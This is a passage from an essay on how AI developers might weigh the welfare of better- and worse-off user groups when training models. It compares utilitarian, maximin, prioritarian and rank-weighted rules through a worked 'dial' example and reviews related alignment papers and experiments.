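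Harsanyi accepts maximin only as an approximation to utilitarianism. It requires less information about how much people gain and lose, and he thinks it usually recommends much the same policies. A developer who can tell which group is worst off, but not how large the gains and losses are, might reasonably use it. Maximin is risky when a small gain for the worst-off group means large losses for others, but even a rough estimate would often reveal such cases.

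B's early gains on the dial take less from A than its later ones do. Moving from 0.1 to 0.3 gives B 57% of what it would gain from going all the way to 0.5, while A loses a third of what it would lose. In the last step, from 0.4 to 0.5, each member of B gains 0.11 and each member of A loses 0.09. Because A has nine members for each member of B, A loses more than seven units for each one that B gains. Someone can think that B deserves a lot of extra weight and still reject that last step.

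### Tiny, misidentified and strategic groups

Maximin gives a group the same power whatever its size. If B were one user in a million, moving the dial from nearly 0 to 0.5 would make the other users together lose about 333,000 units of welfare for each unit B gained. The smaller the groups a developer considers, the more likely it is that one of them has very unusual wishes or is almost impossible to please, and maximin would let that group determine the dial's setting.

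Developers may also help the wrong people. MaxMin-RLHF groups people who want the same things, but such people needn't be equally well off. And if the data contained a third, smaller group, a method with two clusters would have to assign its members to the other two, and nobody would notice if they were the worst off.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies a similar problem in the distribution of aid. In its model, an administrator can help either the worst-off individuals or everyone in the worst-off units, such as districts. Aid does little for people near the top of the welfare scale, so targeting units wastes money when many of their members are doing well. Targeting units works best when unit membership is a good predictor of welfare, and it can beat targeting individuals when data is expensive and individual welfare is hard to predict. This gives developers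 who know little about individual users some reason to target groups. But their mistakes do more harm than misdirected aid, which is only wasted, because changing an AI's behavior for people who don't need the change also hurts everyone who wanted the opposite.

Finally, maximin rewards people for understating their welfare. Suppose members of B report half their true welfare. Maximin then sets 1 − x² equal to half of 1 − (1 − x)², which puts the dial at 0.73. B's true welfare rises from 0.75 to 0.93 and A's falls from 0.75 to 0.46. If A halves its reports too, the dial returns to 0.5, and both groups have a reason to understate their welfare further. Under the utilitarian rule, people gain by overstating their stakes instead, but a small group can't do much harm this way. If B doubles its reported welfare, the dial moves only from 0.1 to 0.18 and A loses 0.02.

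Some rules are immune to this kind of manipulation. Wojtowicz and colleagues take random dictatorship, the labeller lottery described earlier, as their main example. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only if the lottery draws them, and then they get whatever they ask for. But on the dial this gives B an expected welfare of only 0.10, even less than the utilitarian rule does, so B would give up a lot of welfare for that protection.

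A less drastic safeguard is to use χ to cap a group's weight. In the mixture of average and worst case, a group that makes up a share μ of users has a total weight of at most (1 − χ)μ + χ. With χ = 0.1, a group of one user in a million gets at most about a tenth of the weight. In the dial example, that would put x at 0.1 and leave everyone else with 0.99, however badly off the group claimed to be.

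## Weighted priority for worse-off groups

Someone who rejects maximin's last step, which moves the dial from 0.4 to 0.5, may still want to go well beyond the utilitarian setting of 0.1. They need a rule like the prioritarians', which gives group B's gains a lot of extra weight while B is badly off, and less as B's welfare rises.

### Nagel's two children

The usual introduction to the view is a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts rough numbers on the choice:

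| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

In one example, a parent of two children, one of them disabled, must choose between moving to the city and moving to the suburb. Compared with the suburb, the city would make the disabled child better off by 1 unit and the other child worse off by 5, so a utilitarian parent picks the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the benefit is smaller, and he calls moving to the city an egalitarian decision.

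Parfit suspects that the urgency of helping the disabled child has little to do with equality. If helping would be just as urgent without a healthy sibling, then the parent is moved by how badly off the child is, not by the gap between the children. Parfit calls this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone in group B at 0.19 matters equally whether group A is at 0.99 or at 0.19. Making A worse off is therefore not an improvement in any respect, so prioritarians escape the levelling down objection.

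Under weighted priority, a large enough benefit to the better-off can outweigh a small one to the worse-off. Parfit says we simply have to judge how large the benefit must be.

### Useful resources and important welfare

Utilitarians often favour the badly off too, because resources usually do more good for people who have few of them. Suppose 10,000 extra training examples would raise the quality of a model's answers by 0.05 if they were in a low-resource language and by 0.001 if they were in English. If the two languages had the same number of users, a utilitarian would choose the low-resource language without giving its users any extra weight.

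The Priority View is the separate claim that gains in welfare itself matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Each unit in Parfit's numbers is an equally large benefit, so going from 9 to 10 helps a person as much as going from 24 to 25, but prioritarians think the step from 9 to 10 matters more. Parfit writes that, just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

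He points out that the claim about resources is an empirical generalization with exceptions. A language might have so little text that 10,000 more examples would barely improve a model's performance in it, while the same number would fix a common fault in the model's English. A utilitarian would then choose English. A prioritarian would still give extra weight to any gain for speakers of the smaller language, but that gain might be too small to outweigh the benefit to English speakers.

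The utilitarian setting of the dial is 0.1 rather than 0 because Group A's welfare falls slowly near its preferred end, so Group A loses little when Group B makes its first gains. Any move beyond 0.1 has to be justified by giving moral priority to the worse-off group.

### A sum of curved scores

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prioritarianism states the rule formally. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. A prioritarian first puts each person's welfare through a function g and then adds up the results:

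g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(u_N).

The function g must be strictly increasing, so that more welfare is always better, and strictly concave, meaning that its graph gets flatter as it rises. The same gain then adds more to the total when it goes to someone worse off. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, so prioritarianism is a family of rules.

Three axioms distinguish this family from its rivals. The entry states them in addition to some basic conditions: two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both, one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and it makes no difference who occupies which position.

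Under the *Pigou-Dalton* principle, moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the gap between them shrinks, no welfare is lost and nobody else is affected. The principle therefore ranks (7, 5, 25, 5) above (10, 2, 25, 5). Utilitarians rank them as equally good because both add up to 42.

Under *separability*, the ranking of two options doesn't depend on the shares of people who get the same in both. If a rule ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (10, 3, 5, 5), it must also rank (5, 5, 80, 30) above (10, 3, 80, 30), because only the first two people's shares differ within each pair.

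As noted earlier, leximin violates the *continuity* axiom. Leximin ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the worst-off people tie at 1 and the second worst-off has 9 instead of 7. But if everyone in the first list loses a millionth of a unit, the worst-off person drops just below 1 and the ranking reverses.

| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
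| Prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank-weighted (generalized Gini) | Yes | No | Yes |

Given the basic conditions, only prioritarian rules satisfy all three axioms. In outline, Separability and Continuity imply that, with at least three people, the score is a sum with one term for each person. Every term uses the same function because it doesn't matter who is who. The function is increasing because benefits are good, and concave because of Pigou-Dalton.

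Utilitarians reject Pigou-Dalton, so the theorem won't persuade them unless they have an independent reason to accept that principle. The entry reports Matthew Adler's argument for it, which gives each affected person a claim to the outcome that is better for them. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, the two people have the same amount at stake. If anything else affects the strength of their claims, it is presumably how well off they are, and then the worse-off person has the stronger claim. A utilitarian can answer that only the amount at stake matters, and the argument seems to end at that disagreement.

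### The power function on the dial

The most common choice of g is the power function, u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln u at γ = 1. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses it to assess how generative AI tools communicate with their users. The paper identifies γ = 0 as utilitarian, γ = 1 as Nash welfare (which ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's utilities), and infinite γ as maximin.

The slope of this function, u^(−γ), is the weight given to a small benefit. Doubling a person's welfare halves the weight of any further benefit to them at γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter at γ = 2.

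On the dial, the developer now maximizes

0.9 g(1 − x²) + 0.1 g(1 − (1 − x)²).

Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

9x/(1 − x) = (u_A/u_B)^γ.

The left side is the total welfare that group A loses for each unit that group B gains. The right side is how many times more a unit counts when it goes to B than when it goes to A. The developer should keep raising x until the two sides are equal. At γ = 0 the right side is 1 and x = 0.1, as before. At γ = 1 the equation becomes 10x³ − 19x² − x + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.216.

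| γ | x | u_A | u_B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 doubles B's welfare and lowers average welfare by just over 0.01. Even γ = 10 does not reach the maximin outcome, because the last few steps toward it would greatly reduce A's welfare.

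Nagel's example of the children shows how strong these priorities are. At γ = 1, which compares products instead of sums, the suburb still wins by 25 × 9 = 225 to 20 × 10 = 200. At γ = 2, the city wins narrowly. So a parent who shares Nagel's judgment and accepts Parfit's rough numbers needs a γ of nearly 2.

### Training weights that fade

A developer doesn't have to solve any equations to use this rule. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and each group has a gradient, ∇u, which is the direction of change that would raise its welfare fastest. If μ is a group's share of users, the gradient of the prioritarian objective is

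Σ μ × u^(−γ) × ∇u,

summed over the groups. This is the utilitarian gradient with each group's contribution multiplied by u^(−γ).

With γ = 1 and the dial at 0.1, group B's weight is 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53 and group A's is 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91, so B gets 37% of the total weight although it makes up a tenth of users. When the dial reaches 0.216, B's weight has fallen to 0.26 and A's has risen slightly to 0.94, which leaves B with 22% of the total. B's priority fades automatically, so nobody has to decide when to reduce it. Under maximin, B would have all of the weight until the two groups were level.

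The weights and welfare depend on each other, so they have to change together gradually. If a developer trained the model fully on one set of weights before computing the next, the dial at γ = 1 would swing from 0.10 to 0.37 to 0.14 to 0.30 and take many rounds to settle near 0.22. At γ = 2 it would go from 0.10 to 0.75 to 0.02 to 0.98 and never settle. Recomputing the weights for each small training update avoids these swings.

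The weights also magnify errors in measuring the welfare of the very worst-off. At γ = 2, a group whose welfare is 0.02 gets a weight of 2,500 per member, and a group at 0.01 gets 10,000. An error of 0.01 can therefore quadruple a group's weight, and the weight is infinite at a welfare of zero. Anyone using the power function near zero would want to cap the weights.

### Methods that optimize curved objectives

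Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply the power function to what they call parties, each of which may be a single person or a group. They begin with a small example of what pooled data loses. Half the population gives three options rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons come out even for every pair of options, so a single reward model has no way to find the compromise. With separate reward models, the product of the two groups' rewards is ¼ for the middle option and 0 for the others, so Nash welfare picks it. (The plain utilitarian sum doesn't, since all three options add up to 1.)

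The method assumes that the parties' tastes differ along a small number of shared dimensions, so it can use everyone's data to estimate each party's reward model. To choose a model cautiously, it computes each candidate's welfare score from the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, then picks the candidate with the highest score. This prevents a candidate from winning just because there is little data about it.

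Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen model falls short of the best possible score. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each party, so four times as much data halves it. It has the same form for the utilitarian, Nash and maximin objectives, which means that, on this analysis, giving priority to the worse-off does not make the statistical problem noticeably harder. They tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. It came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooled training did at every sample size. The pooled models still fell short with more data because no single reward model could represent all three clusters. The simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests the method, since it had nine possible actions and no language model.

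Two of their choices strongly affect how much priority any party gets. They weight parties equally, whatever their size, which on the dial would put x at 0.5 for every γ. They also add a constant to all the rewards, because the power function needs positive numbers, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different models. On the dial, adding 1 to both groups' welfare moves the γ = 1 setting from 0.22 to 0.15, and adding 10 moves it to 0.11, which is nearly utilitarian. A developer who picks a large constant to keep the rewards positive can therefore remove most of the priority without anyone noticing.

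*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using an exponential instead of a power. In the version that favours the worse-off, a benefit to someone with reward r gets a weight proportional to e^(−ar), where a sets the strength of the priority. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward multiplies every weight by the same number, so the relative weights stay the same. With a = 1, the dial goes to 0.18 and B gets 0.32, wherever the zero is set.

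The drawback is that the unit of reward now has to be meaningful, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling a. The theorem of Deschamps and Gevers applies to scales on which both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so fixing the unit allows intermediate priority without a meaningful zero. A fixed unit suits reward models fairly well, because Bradley-Terry scores have a natural unit as long as everyone chooses equally consistently. Adding a different constant to each person's rewards would still change the weights.

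Park and colleagues prove a guarantee that also improves with the square root of the number of comparisons per person. Their only test of this kind of aggregation treated the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries as if they were three people, so it provides no evidence about groups of users. They also present sample summaries from the test without measuring the results.

They also worry about dishonest labellers, and propose charging each labeller for the harm their report does to the others. Under their assumptions, labellers then do best by reporting honestly, but few companies will want to charge the people who label their data. The power function offers some protection without charges at γ = 1, where the units of welfare don't matter. If group B reports half its true welfare, the dial doesn't move. At γ = 2, the same false report would move it from 0.28 to 0.35.

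A practical obstacle remains. Developers have efficient ways to train for a weighted sum of rewards, but a sum of curved rewards is harder. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, turn the curved problem into a series of weighted sums:

1. Choose a target, such as every combination of rewards whose power mean is at least some number c.
2. Find the nearest point in the target to the average rewards achieved so far.
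3. Use the direction from the current rewards to that point as the weights in an ordinary weighted sum, and find the best model for it.
4. Update the average and go back to step 2.

The rewards that are furthest behind get the most weight in the next round, much as they would under u^(−γ). Step 3 can take very little compute, because it needs no new training if the developer already has a specialist model for each reward. Raising each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives the best model for the weighted sum.

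Xiong and Singh prove that the method's distance from the target approaches the smallest achievable as the data and the number of rounds grow. They tested a simplified version with seven rounds on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, using pairs of rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With a power equivalent to γ = 0.5, this version finished closer to the target than three alternatives in nine of ten settings. For example, with weights of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness, it ended 0.05 from the target, compared with 0.08 to 1.46 for the others.

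The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is less convincing than Xiong and Singh suggest. Their method had the higher minimum reward for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14), but MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum for harmlessness and humour (1.15 against 1.10).

One of the failed alternatives applied the power function directly and replaced negative rewards with zero, because a negative number has no real square root. Xiong and Singh suspect it did badly because the gradient disappears once a reward drops below zero. If the rewards belonged to groups of people, a worst-off group with a negative reward would get no help.

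In these tests, though, the rewards measured qualities of an answer, and the curve gave priority to whichever quality was lagging. Xiong and Singh handle groups with a separate formula based on how far each group is from its own target. The same algorithm would work with one reward per group, and they describe earlier work on groups as a special case, but they didn't test the algorithm with one reward per group.

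### Priority by rank

Prioritarians weight each person by how well off that person is. Generalized Gini rules, also called rank-weighted rules, instead use the person's rank. The developer ranks everyone from worst-off to best-off and gives larger weights to people nearer the bottom.

In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a view of this kind. She agrees with Parfit that inequality isn't bad in itself, and that a more even spread of the same total is better. But she thinks the worse-off deserve extra weight because they are *relatively* worse off. In her example, Ann has 200, Bob has 100 and Cecil has 300. With a weight of 5 for the worst-off person, 3 for the middle and 1 for the best-off, the score is 5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 1,400. The same total split evenly, with 200 each, would score 1,800.

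The encyclopedia entry describes one of Buchak's arguments for such rules. In it, you choose a society without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak thinks you should be cautious and give the possibility of ending up near the bottom more weight than its probability alone would give it. Her theory of cautious choice then yields a rank-weighted rule. Anyone who thinks a rational person should maximize expected utility will reject the extra weight.

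With only two groups, the earlier rules that modestly penalize the gap and that mix the average with the worst case are both rank-weighted. Each gives B a fixed amount of extra weight while it is worse off. In another of Buchak's illustrations, the best-off share p of the population gets a weight of p². Group A then has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81 and group B has the remaining 0.19, so x = 0.19 on the dial. Multiplying average welfare by one minus the Gini coefficient gave the same setting because it is the same rule. B's weight would be 0.19 whether its welfare was 0.01 or 0.70.

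The encyclopedia entry gives a case that separates rank from level. Able has 50 and Baker has 100. A change would give Able 4 more and leave Baker with 10 less. A third person, Rick, lives far away and isn't affected. The rank weights are 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose a change would give Able 4 and take 10 from Baker, and a rank-weighted rule gives the worst-off person a weight of 3, the middle person 2 and the best-off person 1. If Rick has 70, Able is at the bottom and Baker at the top, so the change is worth 3 × 4 − 1 × 10 = 2 and should go ahead. If Rick has 10, Able is in the middle, so the change is worth 2 × 4 − 1 × 10 = −2 and should not go ahead. A prioritarian with γ = 1 rejects the change and one with γ = 2 accepts it, regardless of how much Rick has.

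The same thing happens on the dial. Suppose half of all users only ever ask for code, so that the length of explanations makes no difference to them. Groups A and B split the other half, nine to one as before. This is where each rule puts the dial:

| Welfare of the users who want code | Buchak's p² weights | Power function, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (better off than A) | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 (between A and B) | 0.325 | 0.22 |
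| 0.05 (worse off than B) | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Under the rank rule, improving the model's code for some people could be a reason to change the length of its explanations for others, which is hard to accept. Parfit made a similar complaint about average utilitarianism, which makes the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The rank rule is also harder to apply. Under a prioritarian rule, a team working on answer length can ignore people its work doesn't affect, but under the rank rule it has to know how well off they are.

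A defender of relative priority can reply that a person's position relative to others in the group is what matters, so we should expect their priority to depend on who else is in the group. This reply is more plausible for citizens of one country than for users of one chatbot, many of whom have nothing else in common.

### Is it utilitarianism on another scale?

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a separate view from utilitarianism. A prioritarian rule adds up g(u), a function of each person's welfare u. If we define a new welfare measure, u* = g(u), that total is the plain sum of u*, so a prioritarian looks like a utilitarian who measures welfare differently.

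The encyclopedia entry answers that the two measures imply different facts about how much people gain or lose. On the original scale, moving the dial from 0.1 to 0.216 gains each member of B 0.195 and loses each member of A 0.037, a ratio of about 5. On the logarithmic scale, the ratio is about 19. Since A has nine times as many members as B, a utilitarian should reject the move if the true ratio is 5 and accept it if the true ratio is 19. A prioritarian with γ = 1 can accept that the ratio is 5 and still consider the move right. The two views are therefore distinct as long as welfare can be measured without assuming the moral conclusion.

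In *The Priority View*, McCarthy doubts that anyone has settled on a scale for measuring welfare. Welfare could be measured by asking people how much better one outcome is than another, or by asking which gambles they would take. Suppose a user says that a mediocre answer is exactly halfway between a useless one and a perfect one, but would give up a sure mediocre answer for a gamble between the other two only if the chance of a perfect answer were at least 75%. If a useless answer is worth 0 and a perfect one 1, the mediocre answer is worth 0.5 by the first method and 0.75 by the second. The same ranking of outcomes can therefore be prioritarian on the first scale and utilitarian on the second. McCarthy argues that people who find the Pigou-Dalton principle obvious seldom say which scale they have in mind, so their intuitions about it carry little weight.

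This is a real problem for anyone who works from preference data. The Bradley-Terry formula can equally be written as

P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

People's choices do not determine whether an answer's welfare is r or e^r. A utilitarian who uses r and a prioritarian who uses e^r with γ = 1 would rank single answers identically, since ln e^r = r, so the data could not distinguish their views.

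I don't think that makes prioritarianism empty, but it does make a bare statement such as "we used γ = 1" nearly meaningless.

A developer has to say what the welfare scores measure and ideally support them with evidence other than choices, such as whether users completed their task.

### Does it miss what is unfair?

Egalitarians, by contrast, object that Group B's members have a complaint beyond being at 0.19, which is that the developer served other people much better. Parfit's analogy leaves this out because his mountaineers have no complaint against people at sea level.

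Prioritarian and egalitarian reasoning can lead to the same training objective. Under the prioritarian rule with γ = 1, the dial setting of 0.1 is as good as giving everyone 0.84, which is 0.07 below the setting's average. The setting of 0.216 is as good as giving everyone 0.87, which is 0.03 below its average. So the prioritarian ranking is also a ranking by average welfare minus a penalty for inequality. The encyclopedia entry cites a theorem that every prioritarian rule can be rewritten this way. An egalitarian could therefore adopt the rule because it penalizes inequality.

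Another part concerns what goes into u. Buchak notes that being left powerless by other people's advantages already makes a person's own life worse, so it belongs in their welfare score. A developer who measures only the quality of answers will miss such effects because that measure of welfare is incomplete.

Some disagreement remains after both answers. Suppose a developer can raise one of two equally large groups from 0.3 to 0.4. One group uses a product that serves everybody at 0.3, while the other uses a product that serves everybody else at 0.95. A prioritarian has no preference between them. Many people would help the second group first, because the developer has shown it can do better by doing so for others.

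That judgment seems to depend on how the gap arose. If the developer neglected the second group, its members have been treated unfairly, and a prioritarian can accept a separate duty to treat people fairly. If the gap exists only because the web contains little text in their language, their complaint looks much more like the first group's. Anyone who still thinks it is stronger must add something to the objective because, whatever its form, g depends only on each person's own welfare, not on what others have.

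## How strong the priority should be

A prioritarian developer still has to pick a value for γ, the exponent that sets how much extra weight the worse-off get. A small benefit to someone with welfare u has a weight of u^(−γ), so γ sets an exchange rate between people. If one person has a welfare of 0.9 and another has 0.3, one small unit of benefit to the worse-off person is worth (0.9/0.3)^γ = 3^γ units to the better-off person. That is 3 units at γ = 1, 9 at γ = 2 and 243 at γ = 5.

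Many people who have no intuition about an exponent do have opinions about exchange rates. Someone who would accept the better-off person losing 5 small units so that the worse-off person can gain 1, but would not accept a loss of 10, has a γ between about 1.5 and 2.1.

These rates hold only for small amounts, because the weights change as welfare changes. Suppose the developer makes a larger transfer, taking 0.1 from the person at 0.9, and part of it is lost before it reaches the person at 0.3. At γ = 1, the transfer is worth making if at least 0.038 arrives. At γ = 5, 0.0006 is enough, so the transfer is worth making even if more than 99% is lost.

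### What an equal share would have to be

There is another way to read γ, which is to ask how much welfare a developer would give up to make everyone equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the equally distributed equivalent as the single level w* which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution:

N × g(w*) = g(u₁) + … + g(u_N).

For two people at 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.60. The equivalent is the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52, at γ = 1 and the harmonic mean, 0.45, at γ = 2. So a developer with γ = 2 would accept losing a quarter of the pair's total welfare if the rest were split evenly. The last column below gives the equivalent for the dial's utilitarian setting, where 90% of users have 0.99 and 10% have 0.19.

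| γ | Units at 0.9 worth one unit at 0.3 | Must arrive if the person at 0.9 gives up 0.1 | Equal share as good as 0.9 and 0.3 | Equal share as good as the dial at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.013 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.0006 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Maximin | No limit | Any amount | 0.30 | 0.19 |

A value of γ can seem reasonable in one column and absurd in another, so it helps to look at more than one. An equal share of 0.36 may seem acceptable for the pair, but on the dial, γ = 5 implies that giving everyone 0.34 would be as good as giving nine users in ten 0.99 and the tenth 0.19. Anyone who finds that hard to believe should want a lower γ.

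The exact value of γ also matters less as γ rises. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases group B's welfare by 0.20, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 0.10. Adding 0.12 more requires a γ of about 5.

### The same number on another scale

All of these figures depend on where zero is on the welfare scale. Suppose a second team measures the same two people but sets zero at a harmful answer instead of a useless one, which raises every score by 0.5 and puts the two people at 1.4 and 0.8. At γ = 2, the exchange rate between them falls from 9 to (1.4/0.8)² ≈ 3.1. For this pair, the second team's γ = 2 is nearly the same policy as γ = 1 on the original scale.

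The second team could raise its γ to about 3.9 to restore the rate of 9, but the two teams' rates would still differ for other pairs. For people at 0.6 and 0.3 on the original scale, the rate would be 4 for the first team and 3.5 for the second. Moving the zero in the other direction has a bigger effect. If every score were 0.2 lower than on the original scale, the first pair would be at 0.7 and 0.1, and γ = 2 would give a rate of 49.

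So a developer can't take a γ from someone else's paper and apply it to its own scores. It would do better to start with two concrete levels of service, such as a model that handles most requests in a user's language and one that fails at most of them. It can decide how many users at the better level would each need a small gain to outweigh the same gain for one user at the worse level, then work out which γ gives that rate on its own scale.

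### Choosing without knowing your place

One way to argue for a particular exchange rate is to ask which one people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which group they belong to. They couldn't favour their own group, so their choice has some claim to be fair. But philosophers who accept this method disagree about what people would choose.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates the disagreement with two policies. One leaves 20% of people at a welfare of 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. The other gives everyone 4.

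Harsanyi assumes that you have an equal chance of being each person and that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility. The unequal policy has an expected utility of 4.01, so it narrowly wins. Rawls assumes that you can't assign any probabilities to the places you might occupy, and he thinks a chooser in that position should judge each policy by its worst place. The unequal policy's worst place has a utility of 1, so it loses badly.

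Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but denies that rational people have to maximize expected utility. With the p² weights from the previous section, now applied to a benefit's probability p, the calculation goes like this:

- everyone gets at least 1, which counts in full;
- there is an 80% chance of getting 3 more, with a weight of 0.64;
- there is a 30% chance of getting 2 more again, with a weight of 0.09;
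- there is a 1% chance of getting a final 1, with a weight of 0.0001.

The total is 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001 ≈ 3.10, so the equal policy wins comfortably.

The encyclopedia entry describes an argument that, unlike these, leads to a prioritarian rule. It keeps Harsanyi's equal chances and expected-utility theory but drops the Bernoulli premise that a gamble is exactly as good for you as the average welfare it offers. It instead takes a gamble's value for you to be the average of some curved function h(u), so that losing a unit matters more than gaining one. Choosing behind the veil then gives exactly the prioritarian rule with g = h. With h(u) = ln u, the unequal policy is as good as a guaranteed welfare of 3.43.

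| Argument | Chance of being each person | Attitude to risk | Unequal policy is as good as a sure | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Equal | Neutral | 4.01 | Utilitarian |
| Expected utility without Bernoulli, h = ln u | Equal | Gains matter less at higher welfare | 3.43 | Prioritarian, γ = 1 |
| Buchak, with p² | Equal | Gains matter less when less likely | 3.10 | Rank-weighted |
| Rawls | Unknown | Only the worst place matters | 1 | Maximin |

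The main question is how a rational person should treat the risk of ending up badly off (and, for Rawls, whether there are any probabilities to work with). The veil therefore turns the question of how much priority the worse-off should get into one about how cautious a chooser should be. This is some progress, because we can measure caution. The previous section imagined a user who rates a mediocre answer halfway between a useless one and a perfect one, but would give it up for a gamble between those two only if the chance of a perfect answer were at least 75%. If useless is 0 and perfect is 1, that user's choices fit a γ of about 0.58.

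People differ in how cautious they are, and Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. She still argues that people behind the veil of ignorance should lean towards caution. That supports giving the worse-off some priority but doesn't determine how much.

Rawls's argument gives a definite answer, but it fits a chatbot poorly. Buchak notes that it relies on three conditions: probabilities are unavailable, people care little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and the alternatives have much worse worst cases. The third condition holds for the dial, since maximin guarantees 0.75 and the utilitarian setting leaves some users with 0.19. The first two look doubtful, because the developer knows that 90% of users are in group A, and most people would presumably care about the difference between 0.75 and 0.99.

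Buchak's position has critics. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that, when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's use of the veil leads to choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) criticizes the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

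The encyclopedia entry points out that one can also reject the veil. Somebody who gambles with their own welfare accepts a possible loss for a possible gain. But the members of group B never had a 90% chance of belonging to group A, and telling them that they would have accepted the gamble doesn't give them any of its benefits.

### Asking people about an AI assistant

Another approach is to study what people choose. The most relevant experiments are by Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They recruited 2,508 people online and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant played a computer game about harvesting trees in a group with three bots, where some positions offered a much better harvest than others.

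Before playing, participants chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. In practice, the second principle meant helping players who were already doing well. The experiment compared participants who knew their place in the game when they chose with those who didn't.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, but the sample was small and the plausible range ran from 2.7 to 37.6. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If a third of people who know their place choose help for the disadvantaged, multiplying their odds by 2.6 would raise that share to 57%.

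Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stuck to their choice by moving them to new places after the game and asking again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose from that principle. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their place. There was no such difference among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a reason to switch, as 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

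The veil had no clear effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but still showed participants bar charts of the harvests. So the words "most disadvantaged" may explain much of the veil's effect in the other studies. The fifth study had only 235 participants, but the first was about the same size and found the largest effect.

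The participants' reasons don't match the philosophers' arguments well. If choosing behind the veil is a decision about risk, cautious people should be more likely to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. Risk explained very little, though the gap probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, when "fairness" is a natural word to describe the choice. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, in which people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves.

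None of this gives a value for γ, because there were only two principles to choose from. Someone whose γ is just high enough to prefer helping the disadvantaged makes the same choice as someone who believes in maximin. The setting was also narrow. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that they would like to see tests with other AI applications and a wider range of cultures.

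### Asking people about compromises

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) come closer to putting a number on the priority. They asked American adults to pick the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). Choosing the proposal with the largest product is the Nash welfare rule, which is the same as γ = 1.

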